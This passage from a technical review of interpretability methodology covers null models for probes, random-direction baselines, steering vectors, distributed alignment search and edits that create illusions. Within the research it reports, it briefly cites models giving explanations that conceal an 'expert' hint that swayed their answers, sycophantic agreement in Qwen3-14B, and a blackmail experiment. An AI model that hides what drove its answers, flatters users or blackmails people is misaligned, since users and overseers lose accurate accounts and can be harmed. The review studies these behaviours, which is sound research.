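Text has the same problem. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 tokens from 20 passages, and the label is the passage's topic, so all 500 tokens in a passage share it. If activations along some direction also stay about the same within a passage, there are only 20 independent examples, and an unrelated direction will typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, with the label. If the researcher shuffles the labels token by token, the null correlations will be around $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$,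 or 0.01, so the unrelated direction will look about 22 times stronger than chance. Shuffling labels between whole passages avoids this.

*Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* makes the same point about brain scans. If successive scans resemble each other, researchers cannot freely exchange their labels, and a study of several people has to treat each person, rather than each scan, as the unit.

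*Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes to follow a quantity through a sequence, such as the depth of nested brackets. Its control shuffles whole series of labels between sequences, so the labels keep any pattern that depends on position, such as brackets being shallow at the start. On the bracket task, control probes scored about 24%, no better than guessing from position alone, while real probes scored 100%. This rules out position as the explanation for the real probes' accuracy. The control is less suited to detecting memorised words, which control tasks for probes were designed to detect.

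A null model can also shuffle labels only among similar cases. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) examines how models trained on biological data arrange genes, using labels for which genes regulate which. Genes that regulate each other often rise and fall in activity together, so a model could appear to encode regulation when it has only picked up this shared activity. One null in the study therefore shuffles the labels only among pairs of genes with similar shared activity and similar numbers of neighbours. The study lists the choice of null among its most consequential decisions.

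### Random directions that are too weak or too close

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, including those in which activations vary most. Pushing a model's activations along a random direction often has very little effect, so almost any direction taken from real data will look special by comparison.

The errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed "pathological" mostly because they were compared with directions the model hardly uses. In 2024, Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a random direction, which suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something important. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed the measurement but used a different null,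 moving the activation along the difference between two random activations drawn with the same covariance as real ones. These moves generally had about as much effect as the SAE errors, although the match varied by layer.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a null that was too strong. An earlier study had pushed each activation towards another random activation, which partly erases the original one. This erasure has a large effect by itself, so a meaningful direction could fail the comparison just because moving along it left the original activation in place.

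Directions of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, so Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Their steering vector was meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users just to please them. They built it by averaging the activation differences within 128 pairs of contrasting answers, then compared it with three kinds of direction, using 320 of each.

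| Random directions | Draws with at least the real effect | Corrected $p$ | Draws with a cosine of 0.5 or more to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal components | 0 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Same pairs, with each difference's sign chosen at random | 4 | 0.016 | 25% |

The vector's average effect passed the first two comparisons at the 1% level set in advance, but failed the third. Someone who ran only the first comparison would have reported a specific effect. In all three comparisons, the vector failed a separate requirement about the questions on which it worked worst.

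All four directions from the third null that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were close to being copies, even though this null looks like the strictest because it uses the same data and the same method. If all 128 differences were identical, flipping some of their signs and rescaling the average would return either the original vector or its opposite. About half the null draws would then equal the real vector, and $p$ would be about 0.5, so a perfectly consistent concept could never pass the test. Luo and colleagues kept their negative verdict, which is valid under the test's assumptions, but they recommend publishing the cosines between the null directions and the real one alongside the $p$-value. This takes almost no extra work and would show when a null contains the effect it should exclude.

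Comparison with a direction fitted to meaningless labels can nevertheless reveal a problem that comparison with a random direction misses. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, and the models almost never mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the explanations still drew on the hint internally. In one model, a fitted direction recovered the hint with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction matched to the geometry of the activations. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hints reproduced 61% to 76% of the fitted direction's effect.

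Most of the effect therefore did not require the right labels. *SteerCheck* gives a reason to check how closely the scrambled directions resembled the real one before calling that part of the effect generic.

### When a match is not a refutation

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failed control only that this experiment did not show that the explanation uses the hint. The model might use the hint in another layer, or in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

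The same caution applies to random networks. They preserve much of their input, so they can match a trained network on anything that is easy to read from the words. In the part-of-speech result, for example, BERT did no better than random networks outside its middle layers, but *The Dead Salmons* notes that the other layers still contain part-of-speech information. Much of it comes from the token vectors and survives random layers, and the trained model could still depend on it. Similarly, finding interpretable SAE latents in a random network does not show that the same latents are false in a trained one.

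Random networks are a more informative null when the task's answer cannot be read from individual words. For example, whether "bank" means a riverbank or a lender depends on the rest of the sentence. A probe given only the vector for "bank" can do no better than always guessing the more common meaning, so a network that beats this baseline must have used information from other words. Random attention layers also mix some information between positions, so researchers still have to run the null to see how well random networks do.

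## Does intervening on the model settle which readout is right?

A readout can outperform every suitable null model and still detect information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore also edit activations while the model runs. If an edit along a direction labelled "plural subject" makes the model write "are" instead of "is", then changes along that direction can affect the model's output as well as reflect its input.

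A common edit, subspace patching, takes two inputs, A and B. The researcher runs the model on B but gives its activation the value that A's activation has along a unit vector $v$:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a $v$ for which the edits change the model's output as a proposed explanation predicts. The researcher then cites the same kind of change on new inputs as evidence for the explanation. The choice of basis matters here too, because the search can build a direction from parts that the model does not connect.

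### A direction that works without carrying the variable

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to show how this happens. Given a number $x$, its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also holds the number, but the output ignores it. The second is always zero in normal runs, though changing it would affect the output. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 gives these results:

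| Direction patched | Activation after the edit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last edit works as well as the edit to the unit that carries the number. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit, and that difference sets the last edit's size. The edit changes the second unit by half the difference, or 2, and the output weight doubles that change to 4.

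Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had traced this ability to two groups of attention heads. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

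Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the activation space of that layer's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream. The neurons' activity passes through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity have no effect on the matrix's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

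| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the main copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

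Replacing the feed-forward layer's whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but it should have had a clear effect if the layer carried the order of the names. Most of the direction's effect also depended on the component of it that the next matrix maps to zero, although patching that component alone had no effect.

Makelov and colleagues expect directions like this in most feed-forward layers between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. They found an even more effective one after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The same mechanism may explain why a small change to one layer's weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even if the layer does not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such changes were nearly equivalent to edits along a single direction, and those edits failed without their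 ignored part.

### An illusion, or a second description of the same network?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that real activations will usually vary partly in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine direction can have an ignored part too. In the toy network, for example, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that shorter vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5. The test would reject the one direction that Makelov and colleagues consider obviously genuine.

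The 1.8 depends on leaving the vector short. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives the full 5, but the combined direction then also gives 5 because its relevant part points the same way. Without rescaling, the combined direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20%. Neither version of the test favours the genuine direction in this network.

A change of basis makes the combined direction look genuine. If we replace the first two units with the directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the first adds $x$ to the output and the second subtracts it, so the network computes $x - x + x$. Patching the combined direction changes the first $x$ from 1 to 5, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In the original basis, the same edit activates a unit that is normally inactive. Both descriptions apply to the same weights and outputs.

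Makelov and colleagues accept this about the toy network. But in GPT-2, the second description would have to mix the feed-forward neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them, and they regard the boundary between the two as meaningful. They also think it unlikely that so many layers contain strong signals that cancel exactly. Their experiment with random weights best supports this view, because training cannot have given a random layer a role in the task.

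Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. They count a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single direction that produces nearly half the effect is substantial. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect such directions to fail on other pairs. That criticism does not apply to the experiment on names, which tested directions on new names and sentence templates.

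When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual-stream direction switched about 70% of answers and the feed-forward direction switched 4%. The two groups therefore largely agree about where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. They still disagree about whether an explanation must respect the boundaries between a model's components, which patching alone cannot resolve.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

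DAS can also test a whole algorithm. The researcher transforms the activation with an invertible map, assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable in the algorithm, swaps those coordinates between two inputs, and reverses the map. The score is the share of edited runs in which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily nonlinear, some map achieves a perfect score for any network and any algorithm under five conditions:

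- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Swapping coordinates usually creates a combination that no single input produces. A sufficiently complicated map can send each such combination to an activation that gives the required answer. In that case, the map implements the algorithm, and the score is weak evidence about the network.

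In practice, scores could be high without the last condition. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two comparisons, $a = b$ and $c = d$, have the same result. With linear maps, the score fell sharply in the third layer, so the comparisons looked easier to locate in earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained version of the network.

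They repeated the test with the task about names on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. But the maps failed on names absent from their training data. A perfect map exists under the theorem's conditions, but a map learned from examples is not guaranteed to work on new examples.

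Restricting the map prevents this kind of matching, but every restriction relies on an assumption about how the network stores information. Leaving the neurons as they are assumes that separate neurons hold separate variables, while allowing only a rotation assumes that variables occupy separate linear subspaces. If the network stores a variable in some other way, a restricted search may miss it, as linear probes missed the colour of the discs in Othello.

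Linear maps followed the largest Pythia model's accuracy more closely during training, which suggests they are the better choice. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but could not justify it formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, although researchers who search mainly with them would be unlikely to find an exception. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under every matching edit does not establish where the network represents each variable.

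### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

A linear map can also appear to reveal a variable that the model does not have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B for a rule that puts "is" after masculine singular subjects and "are" after feminine singular ones, which no competent model of English should follow. Using a rotation followed by a general linear map on only two coordinates, they found an edit that strongly affected the verb.

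A rotation reads and writes a variable along the same direction, so it can move at most half of a difference from one direction into a perpendicular one, as in the toy network. A general linear map can read along one direction, write mostly along another, and amplify the difference by any amount, so a small difference in gender can push the activation far along a direction that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into tight enough groups and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

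They also tested a variable that a researcher might propose, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91. Replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not do this reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could.

To see how the map worked, the researchers moved activations across its two-dimensional plane and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. The model's normal activations all lay in a region where the answer did not change. When the researchers repeated the test with a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, the activations for each kind of sentence already lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

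Makelov and colleagues' example is a special case in which the model ignores the reading direction altogether. Here the model may use that direction for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she". This avoids Wu and colleagues' objection about ignored parts, but we have to know that the two directions are unrelated. That is clear for gender and verb number, but less clear for carrying.

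### Comparing edits from four readouts

If interventions could settle which readout is right, the right one should be the one whose edits are most effective. Bhalla and colleagues compared readouts this way, using a method for each that turns edits into changes in the activation. An SAE already has a decoder for this. For the two lenses, they used an approximate inverse of the projection onto the vocabulary, and for probes, they added the probe's weights directly to the activation.

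They tried to steer four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, towards ten topics on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". They counted an edit as successful if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the output. Among edits of the same relative size, those made with the logit lens and tuned lens generally succeeded most often. Edits made with SAEs, like those made with probes, had to be much larger. The exception was a dictionary trained on labelled topics, which was available for only one model.

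When outputs stayed almost as coherent as normal, edits based on the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and edits based on the tuned lens about 60%. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than any of the edits. No readout was reliable across models for religion, gendered language or French.

This ranking does not show which readout describes the activation best. An SAE edit can fail because the latent's label is wrong. For example, one latent labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans instead. Using the SAE also replaces the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which changes what the model computes even before anyone edits a latent. The lenses had an advantage because their directions correspond to words and the test counted words.

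### Making the model say the word

Suppose we add $c\,u$ to the residual stream, where $u$ is the unembedding row for "yoga". Leaving normalisation aside, this raises the score of "yoga" by $c\|u\|^2$ even if the change doesn't affect any later layer's output, because the residual stream carries it to the end of the model. A rise of 5 multiplies the probability of "yoga" by about 150 relative to a word whose score stays the same. The edit could therefore succeed even if the model never used that direction to represent yoga.

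Bhalla and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. At the highest intervention strengths, every readout made the models repeat themselves, but only the lenses made them repeat tokens related to yoga. At moderate strengths, the logit lens produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica. Coherent text doesn't rule out the simple explanation, because once the model has written "yoga", the word is part of its context and the model can continue as if a user had typed it.

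Subtracting a word's direction is just as ambiguous. The model may keep the concept but stop writing the word, and the word's absence then changes what the model writes next. This may have happened when Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the directions for "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail experiment.

A researcher can separate these explanations by measuring something other than the edited word. They can insert "yoga" into the text without editing any activation, then check whether the continuation changes in the same way. They can also ask a question whose answer is a different word, as when swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs.

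### Checks that make an edit informative

An edit may also work by activating a part of the network that is silent in normal runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example with these activations:

| Class | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

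The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the network's output to "A". One unit in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero for all four normal activations but 0.5 for the edited one. That unit alone causes the change, so the edit gives no evidence about how the network normally classifies inputs as A.

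Grant and colleagues found that average differences, SAE reconstructions and DAS all moved activations away from their normal distribution in real models. This shift doesn't by itself invalidate a result, and it is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. They recommend reporting how far the edited activations have moved and repeating the edit in other contexts, where an edit that seemed safe may alter the output.

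Editing along random directions of the same length tests whether any edit of that size would have worked. This is a weak comparison for DAS, which optimises its directions. A fairer control is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, or for a variable the model should not have, such as gender controlling the verb.

An edit's side effects show how specific it is, and an imprecise direction can make them large. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda warns that errors in a direction matter more for editing than for reading. Suppose an estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one. Removing the activation's component along the estimate leaves 36% of the concept and adds an unrelated change about half as large as the original concept. Subtracting enough to remove the concept completely increases the unrelated change to 75% of the original concept's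 size.

If an independent method finds nearly the same direction, that direction is less likely to be an artifact of the search. Makelov and colleagues computed a second residual-stream direction for the task about names, using the gradient of the later heads' attention. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for typical random directions. They also confirmed that the earlier heads wrote to the DAS direction. Agreement is less convincing when the two methods use the same data. Bhalla and colleagues' probes and steering vectors pointed in similar directions, probably because both were derived from the same sentences.

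Testing on new inputs can show that a map has memorised its examples, as new names did for the nonlinear maps. In small synthetic tasks, Grant and colleagues also found that the map did worse on a related task the further the edits had moved activations from normal. However, the edits in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out examples, so a stronger test checks a prediction that the search did not optimise. If Llama used the carry direction, removing it should damage addition. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. Sutter and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the model did not need the subspace, though later layers can sometimes compensate for what was removed.
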